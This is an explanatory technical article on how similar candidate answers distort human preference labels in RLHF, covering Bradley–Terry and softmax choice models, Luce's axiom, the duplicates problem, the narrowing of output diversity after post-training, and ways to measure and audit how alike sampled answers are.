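# Similar candidate answers and the human preference labels they produce

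## How preference labels are collected and what the standard model assumes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule, such as being helpful or striking the right tone, because people who can't define a good answer can often still pick the better of two. Early work applied the method to control problems (Christiano and colleagues used it on Atari games in 2017), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one part of today's post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. Developers also fine-tune the model on example answers and run reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Training on human preferences mostly affects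 style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

Turning these judgements into a training signal requires a statistical model of how people choose. The usual model dates from 1928 and assumes that choices depend only on the options' scores, not on how similar the options are. In RLHF, the options are usually answers from a single language model, and many of them are very similar.

### One prompt, from sampling to training

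In one of Lambert's examples, a user writes to the model in a panic about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. By the time RLHF starts, developers have already taught the model to reply to such a message instead of continuing it. This model is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible answer. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities.

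Running the policy twice on the prompt draws two answers from the same distribution. One might bluntly tell the user that they'll be fine and should practise their slides and get some sleep. The other might be warm, offering sympathy before suggesting a single practice run and rest. But both could just as easily be warm near-copies that differ only in wording.

An annotator then sees two or more answers together, called the candidate set, and picks the best. Some interfaces ask for a full ranking or allow a tie. The recorded judgement is the preference label. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) write each record as a set of alternatives and the choice made from it. They note that the set is strictly a multiset, because the same message can appear in it twice.

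Developers can partly control which answers are compared. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses a fixed dataset, from online RLHF, which collects more labels during training. Pairs also need not be chosen at random. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), annotators in the original formulation of RLHF were shown the pairs on which several reward predictors disagreed most.

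Developers then train a reward model, usually starting from a copy of the fine-tuned language model, to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They adjust the model until the answers annotators chose score higher than the ones annotators passed over, by a margin that depends on how consistently people chose them.

Finally the policy itself changes. It answers a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version the quantity to maximise is, up to scaling,

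$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward model's score and $\pi_0$ the model from which training started. The second term is a penalty, with strength $\beta$, on how far the policy's distribution has moved from where it began. No annotator takes part in this last step. If the labels gave the reward model a wrong idea of what people like, the policy learns to satisfy the wrong idea.

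Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, trains the policy on the pairwise labels without a separate reward model. It models choices with the same formula, so the assumptions below apply to it too.

### From choices to scores

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo, who worked it out for chess in 1928. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Each option $a$ has a positive strength $v_a$, and

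$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{v_a}{v_a+v_b}.$$

Reward models use the logarithm of strength, $r(a) = \ln v_a$, so the log-odds that $a$ beats $b$ are $r(a) - r(b)$.

If the warm answer has a score of 1.10 and the blunt one has a score of 0, their strengths are $e^{1.10} \approx 3$ and $e^0 = 1$, so the warm answer should win 3 comparisons in 4. Scores of 6.10 and 5 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

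In practice, the scores have to be inferred from the labels. If 75 of 100 annotators chose the warm answer, the fitting procedure finds the win probability $p$ that makes those labels most likely by minimising $-75\ln p - 25\ln(1-p)$. The minimum is at $p = 0.75$, which corresponds to a score gap of $\ln 3$, or 1.10 again. Real datasets seldom have a hundred labels on one pair, so the reward model is fitted to labels from thousands of different prompts, but each label affects the scores in the same way.

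A single pair can't contradict Bradley–Terry, because some gap in scores will always match the observed split. The model constrains the labels only when pairs share an answer, because odds must then multiply along the chain. Suppose a third, more detailed answer beats the warm one by 2 to 1, and the warm one beats the blunt one by 3 to 1. Under the model, the detailed answer must then beat the blunt one by 6 to 1, even if no one ever compared them. This is convenient because a modest number of labels can place many answers on one scale. It is also a strong assumption, because the same multiplication applies whether the answers are near-copies or have nothing in common.

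For sets larger than two, the standard extension is the formula that machine learning calls softmax and economics calls the multinomial logit:

$$P(y \mid \mathcal{Y}) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} e^{r(y')}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is the candidate set. The detailed answer has strength 6, twice that of the warm one, and a score of about 1.79. Annotators shown all three answers should choose the detailed one with probability 6/10, the warm one with 3/10 and the blunt one with 1/10. Xu and colleagues describe the usual fitting procedure, which minimises the sum of $-\ln P(y \mid \mathcal{Y})$ over all the labels. It works for sets of any size, so the code would not prevent a developer from switching from pairs to sets of four.

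### Luce's choice axiom

In that example the warm answer is three times as popular as the blunt one when the two appear alone (3/4 against 1/4), and still three times as popular once the detailed answer joins them (3/10 against 1/10). This will happen with any scores. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves

$$\frac{P(a \mid \mathcal{Y})}{P(b \mid \mathcal{Y})} = e^{r(a)-r(b)},$$

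in which no other option appears.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had made this property an axiom in 1959. Let $T$ be the full set of options and $S$ a smaller set drawn from it. Luce's choice axiom holds if, for every option $i$ in $S$,

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{P(i \mid T)}{\sum_{k\in S} P(k \mid T)}.$$

Under this assumption, the predicted choice shares for the smaller set are the shares from the full set, with the missing options removed and the rest rescaled to add up to one. The odds between two options then don't depend on what else is available, so the assumption is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

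Softmax implies the axiom, as the cancellation shows. The converse also holds. Hamilton and colleagues give a short proof that takes each option's share in the full set as its strength, which turns the axiom into the softmax formula (or into Bradley–Terry, when $S$ has two members). So a developer who fits softmax to choices from larger sets has assumed exactly Luce's axiom.

Luce intended his axiom only for simple decisions. He thought people make many decisions in stages, first settling on a category and then choosing within it, and he granted that in complex cases the outcome probably depends on the categories. Choosing among several paragraphs of advice may not be a simple decision, particularly if an annotator first decides that a warm answer is best and only then chooses among the warm answers.

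### Scores plus noise

A second way to derive the same formula makes the problem with near-copies easier to see. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person's liking for an option varies at random around a fixed average, and that the person picks whichever option they like most at the time. Economists call this a random utility model. The liking for option $i$ is $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $r_i$ is the average score and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise.

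The noise can represent either one person's changing mood or differences between people whose own tastes are fixed. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that the two interpretations are formally equivalent. The second is often more natural for preference labels, because a pool of annotators will include some who want sympathy and some who find it tiresome.

Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. Softmax comes from a different one, the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that $\varepsilon$ falls below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. The derivation is short. Fix option $i$'s noise at $t$. Option $i$ wins if every rival $j$ has noise below $r_i - r_j + t$. If the noise terms are independent, the probabilities of these events multiply, giving

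$$\prod_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(-e^{-t}e^{r_j-r_i}\right) = \exp\!\Big(-e^{-t}\sum_{j\neq i}e^{r_j-r_i}\Big).$$

It remains to average over $t$, whose density is $e^{-t}\exp(-e^{-t})$. Substituting $u = e^{-t}$ turns the average into

$$\int_0^\infty \exp\!\Big(-u\sum_{j}e^{r_j-r_i}\Big)du = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{r_j-r_i}} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}},$$

where the sum now includes $i$ itself. That is softmax. McFadden credits A. Marley with a constructive proof of this kind and adds the converse: among noise terms that are independent and identically distributed, only this distribution gives the formula. (McFadden's name for it was Weibull.)

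The exact shape of the noise matters little. Hamilton and colleagues report that, with paired data, normal and Gumbel noise usually give very similar fits. The assumption that the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in another is doubtful. How much an annotator likes one warm answer surely reveals nearly everything about how much they like the same answer with two words changed, so the noise in similar answers is correlated.

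### Debreu's recordings and the buses

The economist Gérard Debreu spotted the problem in 1960, while reviewing Luce's book. *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (Kruis, Maris and colleagues, 2019) reprints the passage. A listener can choose among three recordings: a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony under conductor F, and the same symphony by the same orchestra under conductor K. The listener chooses the Debussy over either Beethoven recording with probability 3/5, and chooses each Beethoven recording half the time when offered only those two.

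Those pairs fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, with a strength of 3 for Debussy and 2 for each Beethoven. When all three are available, the axiom gives Debussy 3/7 and each Beethoven 2/7. A listener who prefers Debussy to either Beethoven recording is therefore predicted to choose Beethoven more often than not, only because the shop stocks two recordings of it. One would naturally expect Debussy to keep its 3/5 and the Beethovens to split the rest, 1/5 each. Kruis and colleagues cite later experiments on comparable choices that supported this expectation. They class the pattern as a violation of rationality (their reprint has "rationality" where Debreu wrote "the axiom"), but the listener is not irrational. The formula gets the choice wrong because it counts two recordings of one symphony as separate alternatives to Debussy.

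Most students now learn the objection as the red bus/blue bus problem. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* presents a version in which a car and a bus take equally long, so travellers choose each with probability 1/2. If some of the buses are then painted red and the others blue, and the colours are listed as separate options, all three options have the same score and softmax gives each 1/3. The car's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although only the colour of the buses has changed. The sensible forecast is 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each colour of bus.

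*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) notes that economists call this the duplicates problem and illustrates it with a train and three buses of different colours. Travellers choose any one bus over the train with probability 0.6. When all four options are available, they choose each bus with probability 0.2 and the train with probability 0.4. The train is then the most popular single option, even though it loses to each bus one on one.

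| Choice | Share of the dissimilar option against one rival | Softmax share once the near-copies join | Share people would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debussy, then two Beethovens | 3/5 | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| Car, then two buses | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Train, then three buses | 2/5 | 2/11 | 2/5 |

McFadden shows that a better noise distribution could not fix the model as long as choice probabilities depend only on average scores. Suppose people choose among a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour, and every pairwise choice is an even split. Any model based only on average scores must then treat the three as equal and predict that each is chosen a third of the time when all three are offered together. But people would choose the pony half the time and each bicycle a quarter of the time. A model can match that only if it includes some information about which options are alike.

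Deciding which options are alike is harder than the bus example suggests. Gul and colleagues call two options duplicates if swapping one for the other doesn't change anyone's chances of choosing any other option. By this definition, a red bus and a blue bus are duplicates for a traveller who ignores colour, but not for one who cares about it. Similarly, two written answers may differ by a single word, but if that word gives the wrong dosage, no attentive annotator will treat them as interchangeable.

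Adding a similar option can also increase the share of people who choose its neighbour. Kruis and colleagues recount an experiment by Simonson and Tversky in which 36% of people chose a nice pen over six dollars. When a second group was also offered a clearly worse pen, 2% chose it and the share choosing the nice pen rose to 46%. Softmax predicts a fall to about 35%. Random utility models cannot produce the rise, even with correlated noise, because adding an option to them can never increase another option's share. Debreu's arithmetic therefore describes near-copies of roughly equal merit, which are the usual case, but not the only one, when one policy writes all the answers.

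### Dividing votes, and tilting a single choice

Similarity can distort preference labels in two ways, and they call for separate treatment because only one of them needs a third option.

The problem in Debreu's example is vote splitting. When a candidate set holds several near-copies, the people who like that kind of answer divide their choices among them, so each copy looks less popular than the kind of answer it represents. Xu and colleagues give a language example with three one-word guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". The reward model does not correct for the split. Fitted to the four-way choices of Gul and colleagues' travellers, softmax would score the train above each bus by $\ln 2$, although 60% of the travellers prefer to take a bus.

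Similar answers can split choices between them only when there is a third answer to compete with, so Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is not pronounced in the most common arrangement, where developers fit a reward model to pairs and then train the policy on it. Similarity can still affect pairs, though, by changing how one-sided the choice is. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) illustrates this with Debreu's example of two recordings of a Beethoven symphony and one of Debussy. If the two Beethoven recordings do equally well against the Debussy, Bradley–Terry gives them equal scores and must predict an even split between them. But a listener who knows the symphony well might reliably prefer one conductor.

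The size of such a departure can be put as a single number, decisiveness, written $k$:

$$\text{log-odds that } a \text{ beats } b = k\,\bigl(r(a)-r(b)\bigr).$$

Bradley–Terry is the case $k = 1$. Suppose conductor F's recording wins 41% of the time against Debussy and conductor K's wins 39%. Their scores, measured against Debussy, differ by only 0.08, so the model predicts that F beats K about 52% of the time. If listeners who hear the two side by side choose F 70% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85 and $k$ is about 10. A value below 1 is also possible, for instance if annotators don't bother to look for the difference between two nearly identical answers and click at random.

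A standard reward model has no $k$, so in that model the 70% corresponds to a score gap of 0.85, ten times the gap that the comparisons with Debussy imply. If the dataset contains both kinds of comparison, no single set of scores can match them all.

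## Measuring how alike a model's sampled answers are

When a developer samples several answers from a policy, each answer is drawn independently of the others. If the policy is much more likely to produce one kind of answer, most of the candidates will tend to be of that kind.

Suppose the policy answers the panicking presenter warmly with probability 0.9 and bluntly with probability 0.1. Four independent draws are then all of one kind with probability

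$$0.9^4 + 0.1^4 = 0.6561 + 0.0001 \approx 66\%.$$

In general, if the policy gives kind $i$ with probability $p_i$, then $k$ draws are all of one kind with probability $\sum_i p_i^k$.

| Share of the commoner kind | Two draws alike | Four draws all alike | Four draws, three against one | Four draws, two against two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82% | 65.6% | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.6 | 52% | 15.5% | 49.9% | 34.6% |

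Most labels from the first policy don't show whether people prefer warmth. The second policy does better, but half of its sets of four contain three answers of one kind and one of the other, which is the mixture in which votes split. Drawing more answers helps only slowly. If a policy gives a warm answer with probability 0.9, a developer would need 22 draws for a 90% chance of seeing at least one blunt answer.

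### Why post-training narrows the range

The standard training objective, reward minus a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, has an exact solution. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}.$$

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, use this formula to explain how a slight majority preference among annotators can become near-total in a model's answers. If the starting model gives a warm answer 60% of the time and annotators prefer the warm answer by 55 to 45, the score gap is 0.20. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by $e^{2.0}$, or about 7.4, so the trained model gives one 92% of the time. The chance that four sampled answers are all warm or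 all not warm rises from 16% to 71%.

The penalty slows this process. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward itself, which the penalty only counteracts. This is consistent with the formula, in which all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer as $\beta$ shrinks to zero. But the penalty only keeps the policy near its starting point, so it preserves little variety if the starting model already repeats itself.

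The labels may also make the answers more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that annotators systematically favour familiar text. If they do, a reward model can fit the labels perfectly and still learn to reward the conventional answer. If the score includes a familiarity term $\alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$, the formula raises $\pi_0(y)$ to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$, which makes likely answers likelier even when annotators see no other difference between them.

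Dierking and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They took questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable actions that express opposite cultural values, and trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favour one side. With supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They also favoured that side on topics absent from training and when answering in their own words. RLHF and direct preference optimisation produced the same preference. The models became harder to steer towards the other side, even with explicit instructions, mostly because they lost the ability to recognise which answer expressed it. Because the training signal was one-sided by design, the experiment shows what such training can do but gives little evidence of how far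 any released model has narrowed.

The best evidence for this comes from Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish a checkpoint after each stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks. They measured variety as the average distance between the answers' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. The figures are percentages of the variety in the base model, which has only learned to predict text.

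| Version of Olmo 3 | Change from supervised fine-tuning | Change from direct preference optimisation | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | – | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before preference training began. The fine-tuned model usually generates the candidates for a first round of labelling, so annotators would already be comparing a narrower range of answers. Karouzos and colleagues link the steep fall in Think to its fine-tuning data, which came from only two teacher models. RL-Zero kept its variety but was less accurate, solving 50–61% of a set of school maths problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

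Losing some of the variety was an improvement, because some of it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the narrowing remained on a test of following instructions, 57–64% on maths and under 10% on one of the coding tests. Judges preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, even though the stories had become much more alike.

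*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are more varied than the data they should match, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variety. Narrowing is therefore not inevitable, so developers have to measure each policy they train.

### Five measures and their blind spots

Consider four invented replies to the presenter:

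- A: Stay up tonight practising your slides.
- B: Don't stay up tonight practising your slides.
- C: Do not stay up tonight practising your slides.
- D: Go to bed early. Rest will help more than another rehearsal.

B, C and D give the same advice and A gives the opposite.

The simplest measure is the share of answers that are exact duplicates. Here that share is zero, although B and C differ only by a contraction. Exact matching is still worth running first because it takes little compute and never counts different answers as duplicates, but it gives only a lower limit on repetition.

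Wording similarity compares the words two answers use. The usual version, TF-IDF, gives word $t$ in answer $a$ the weight $w_t(a) = n_t(a)\ln(N/N_t)$, where $n_t(a)$ is how often the word occurs in the answer and $N_t$ is how many of the $N$ texts in a reference collection contain it. Rare words therefore count for more. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights:

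$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t w_t(a)\,w_t(b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t w_t(a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t w_t(b)^2}}.$$

If every word has equal weight and "don't" counts as one word, A has six words, B has seven, and they share six, so their cosine similarity is $6/\sqrt{42} = 0.93$.

| Pair | Same advice? | Wording cosine |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No | 0.93 |
| A and C | No | 0.87 |
| B and C | Yes | 0.80 |
| B and D | Yes | 0 |

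The measure gets the order backwards. Real TF-IDF weights would probably make A and B look even more similar, because "don't" is common and so gets a low weight.

Embedding similarity is supposed to fix this. A sentence encoder, itself a neural network, turns each answer into a vector $e(a)$, and the measure is the cosine between two such vectors. For a pool of $n$ answers, developers usually report the mean over all pairs:

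$$\bar c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos\bigl(e(y_i),e(y_j)\bigr).$$

Embeddings can show that B and D are related despite having no words in common, but they also respond to topic and register, which any two answers to one prompt tend to share. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested how well cosine separates pairs that express the same idea from pairs that don't. Given one pair of each sort, it ranked the same-idea pair higher only 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A pool with one dominant idea and a few quite different ones can also have the same mean $\bar c$ as a pool of mild rephrasings.

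Sampled answers can become more varied in wording while becoming more alike in meaning. In story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while the embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A developer who checked only the wording would have concluded that training had made the stories more diverse. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) raises the same concern about mathematical reasoning, where two solutions can describe the same approach in different words.

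A formatting profile ignores the content altogether. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, count an answer's headings, bullet points, numbered lines, bold spans, code blocks, table rows, paragraphs and emoji, and add its length. They put each count $c_j$ on a log scale and standardise it, which one can write as $z_j = (\ln(1+c_j)-m_j)/s_j$, with $m_j$ and $s_j$ the feature's mean and standard deviation. The distance between two answers is then

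$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_j \bigl(z_j(a)-z_j(b)\bigr)^2}.$$

All four replies to the presenter are short plain paragraphs, so this measure shows almost no difference between them. It is still worth keeping, because Bakshi and colleagues found that surface similarity is better than similarity of meaning at predicting how one-sided people's votes are.

The last measure, coverage, is the number of kinds of answer in a set. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, count two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they had labelled themselves, and used it to compare each new answer with a random member of every existing class. If none matches, the answer starts a new class, and $\text{distinct}_k$ is the number of classes among $k$ answers. The classifier agreed with people on 79 of 100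 test pairs. Of two older models, GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers in ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76.

Counting kinds treats a kind that appears once the same as one that appears six times. The effective number of kinds, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, accounts for each kind's share $p_i$ of the answers. It is 1.4 for the policy that is warm 90% of the time and 1.96 for the one that is warm 60% of the time.

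Both counts depend on what the developer regards as a kind, which no formula can settle. *NoveltyBench* deliberately leaves style and tone out of its definition. Under that definition, the warm and blunt answers to the presenter could easily count as one kind, since both recommend some practice and some sleep, but many preference labels are about tone. Someone interested in values would group answers differently. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) grouped them by the values they expressed and found that 60–80% of sets of four contained no answer expressing traditional values, or none expressing survival values.

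### The Infinity-Chat study

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) report the largest measurement of repetition in answers to ordinary requests. They took 37,426 short English queries that people had sent to GPT-4 and used another model to pick out those with many acceptable answers. They called the resulting 26,070 open-ended queries Infinity-Chat. About 58% of these ask for creative content and 15% for brainstorming.

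The main experiment used 100 of these prompts, checked by people, and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. It covered more than 70 models, 25 of which were reported in detail. The temperature was 1.0, which leaves the token probabilities unchanged, and top-p was 0.9, which limits each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The mean embedding cosine within each pool of 50 answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in about 44%. With min-p sampling at a temperature of 2.0, a method meant to increase variety, 61% of individual pairs were still above 0.8.

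Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers to a prompt and found that they came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers were completely separate from the others', all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models.

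Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers as a baseline. These pairs score between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of them answer different prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition is real, but much less than a comparison with random pairs suggests.

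Newer models also give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a mean similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Of the replies that offered a single metaphor for time, 85% compared it to a river. Four such replies drawn at random from the pool would all use that comparison about 52% of the time. But time was one of the least varied topics. When a model sorted the answers by their main idea, the most common idea accounted for about 72% of answers on "change" and only 23% on "nature".

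Schaeffer and colleagues object that nobody has measured how varied people's own answers to these prompts would be, and the river is a very old human metaphor. This objection matters a great deal for the claim that language models will homogenise human culture, but less for preference labels, because an annotator choosing among four river metaphors can't express a preference for a thief metaphor, regardless of how many people would also have written about rivers.

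Jiang and colleagues then asked people to judge the answers. For each of 50 prompts, they collected 25 ratings on a five-point scale for each of 15 answers, and 25 comparisons for each of 10 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgements. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their choices were split almost evenly among all the options.

The study compared these judgements with scores from six leading reward models and from language models acting as judges, and with the probabilities that 56 language models gave to the answers. The scores tracked people's average ratings less well among answers of similar quality, and among those annotators disagreed about most, than in the full set. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models assign different scores to answers people like equally, which would teach a policy to overvalue one of them.

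That conclusion is plausible, but the drop in correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Removing the clearly good and clearly bad answers leaves mostly small differences in average rating, many of them due to chance, and even an excellent reward model would correlate less well with those. Answers of similar quality also aren't necessarily alike. Two answers can earn the same rating because they are nearly identical or because they appeal equally to people with opposite tastes, and the study does not separate these cases.

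### Auditing candidates before buying labels

Generating answers costs much less than paying people to read them, so a developer can inspect far more candidates than the annotators will see. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that no similarity measure has been validated on open-ended prompts at this scale, which is a reason to use several measures and to read some of the answers.

1. Draw a random sample of a few hundred prompts from those due for labelling. Generate about 20 answers to each with the same checkpoint, system prompt and sampling settings that the real collection will use.

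2. Strip out differences in spacing and capitals, then count exact duplicates.

3. Write down which differences the labels are meant to teach, such as tone, advice or level of detail, and define the kinds accordingly. Do this before looking at any similarity score, because it is tempting to adopt whatever grouping the embeddings suggest.

4. Have people sort the answers to a small number of prompts into those kinds, and have a language model sort the rest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) includes a usable prompt, which asks whether the second answer would give a reader substantially new or different information. The question needs rewording if tone is what matters. Check the model against people on at least a few hundred pairs, since a test on 100 pairs leaves an uncertainty of about eight percentage points either way.

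5. Estimate how often a candidate set will be all of one kind. If $n_i$ of the $n$ answers to a prompt belong to kind $i$, the estimate for sets of $k$ is $\sum_i \binom{n_i}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. With 17 warm answers and 3 blunt ones, that gives 73% for pairs and 49% for sets of four. Work this out for each prompt and then average. A policy that is always warm on half its prompts and 80% warm on the others has an average share of 0.9, but 71% of its sets of four will be uniform, more than the 66% that the average share implies.

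6. Compute wording, embedding and formatting similarity for every pair, and the gap in length. Judge the embedding scores against same-prompt pairs that step 4 placed in different kinds, never against random pairs from different prompts.

7. Read the pairs on which the measures disagree. High wording similarity between different kinds often means a negation or a changed number, and those pairs can be the most valuable in the dataset. Low wording similarity within one kind usually means a paraphrase.

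8. Decide which sets to send out. A set of near-copies is worth paying for if the aim is to learn about fine details, and a waste if the aim is to learn which kind of answer people want. Save the similarity scores with each set before any votes arrive, so that nobody can later choose the measure that best fits the votes.

A developer who collects labels in several rounds should repeat the audit whenever the policy changes, because each round of training can make the next round's candidate answers more alike.

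## Comparing two similar answers

In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote between two nearly identical answers is handled the same way as any other vote. Thurstone's model can handle it differently because it allows the noise in the two answers to be correlated.

### Why shared noise makes a choice more decisive

Recall Thurstone's formula for liking, $U_i = r_i + \varepsilon_i$. Let the noise terms be jointly normal with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the noise in $i$ and the noise in $j$. The annotator picks $i$ if $U_i - U_j$ is positive. This difference is also normal, with mean $r_i - r_j$ and variance

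$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

A normal variable with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ is positive with probability $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Therefore

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}\right).$$

The correlation appears only in the denominator. Suppose two replies to the panicking presenter are both warm. An annotator who finds sympathy tiresome marks both down by the same amount, and subtracting the scores cancels this effect. The remaining noise comes only from the details that differ, so a given score gap is more likely to determine the label. With $\sigma = 1$ and a gap of 0.5, the better answer wins 64% of the time if the noise is uncorrelated and 87% if the correlation is 0.9.

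Now compare this pair with an ordinary pair whose noise has correlation $\rho_0$. For the same score gap, the number inside $\Phi$ is larger by the factor

$$k = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho_0}{1-\rho}},$$

which is Thurstone's version of decisiveness. It applies exactly to the normal curve and approximately to the log-odds that Bradley–Terry uses.

Multiplying the log-odds by a $k$ of 1.37, a value that comes up again below, changes a Bradley–Terry prediction of 55% to 57% (log-odds of 0.20 to 0.27) and a prediction of 70% to 76% (0.85 to 1.16). An even split stays even, and the favourite never changes. If noise in ordinary pairs is uncorrelated, this $k$ implies a noise correlation of $1 - 1/1.37^2 = 0.47$ in the similar pair. If ordinary pairs have a correlation of 0.3, it implies 0.63.

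Votes between near-copies can be close to even when $k$ is high. Suppose two answers differ in $d$ details. Each detail adds $\delta$ to the same answer's average appeal and adds independent noise with standard deviation $\tau$ to the comparison. The score gap is then $d\delta$, but the noise grows only to $\tau\sqrt{d}$, so the vote depends on $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/\tau$. A pair that differs in one detail has a sixteenth of the gap and a quarter of the noise of a pair that differs in sixteen. Its $k$ is four times as large, but its votes are closer to even. A 52–48 split between near-copies can be further from even than their score gap would suggest. Nobody can tell this from the split alone, because measuring $k$ also requires a separate estimate of the gap, usually from comparisons with other answers.

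In *Similarity and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) build a similar ratio into an economic theory of which choices people find hard. They assume that two options become easier to compare as the difference in their value grows relative to the distance between their features. Using experimental data on paired choices, they show that measures based on this idea predict people's errors, their inconsistency and how unsure they feel.

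### When the difference is hard to see

Near-copies can also be harder to judge. If two long answers differ only in one wrong figure, an annotator who skims them may see no difference, however much the figure matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with

$$\text{log-odds that } a \text{ beats } b = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the annotator would see after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that the pair receives, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of picking the first answer. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength in the training objective.) The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of finding out more. Higher costs mean a lower $\beta$.

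A near-even split may then mean that the answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that annotators didn't notice. Bradley–Terry always assumes the first. In the second case, finding out which answer is better takes many more labels of the same kind, because the number needed grows as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$. If annotators pay half as much attention to the difference, about four times as many labels are needed, and if they pay none, more labels don't help.

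If $\eta$ is zero, $\beta$ has the same role as $k$. Bakshi and colleagues interpret the attention account to mean that votes on pairs that are hard to tell apart will look less decisive, the opposite of what correlated noise would produce. Xing's formula alone doesn't determine whether votes on near-copies should look more or less decisive. A careful comparison is easier when there are fewer differences to examine, but harder when the one important difference is buried in a page of identical text. Xing also proves that any set of scores can reproduce any set of vote shares, given suitable values of $\beta$ and $\eta$ for each pair. A researcher therefore can't answer the question from votes alone and needs outside information about which pairs are alike.

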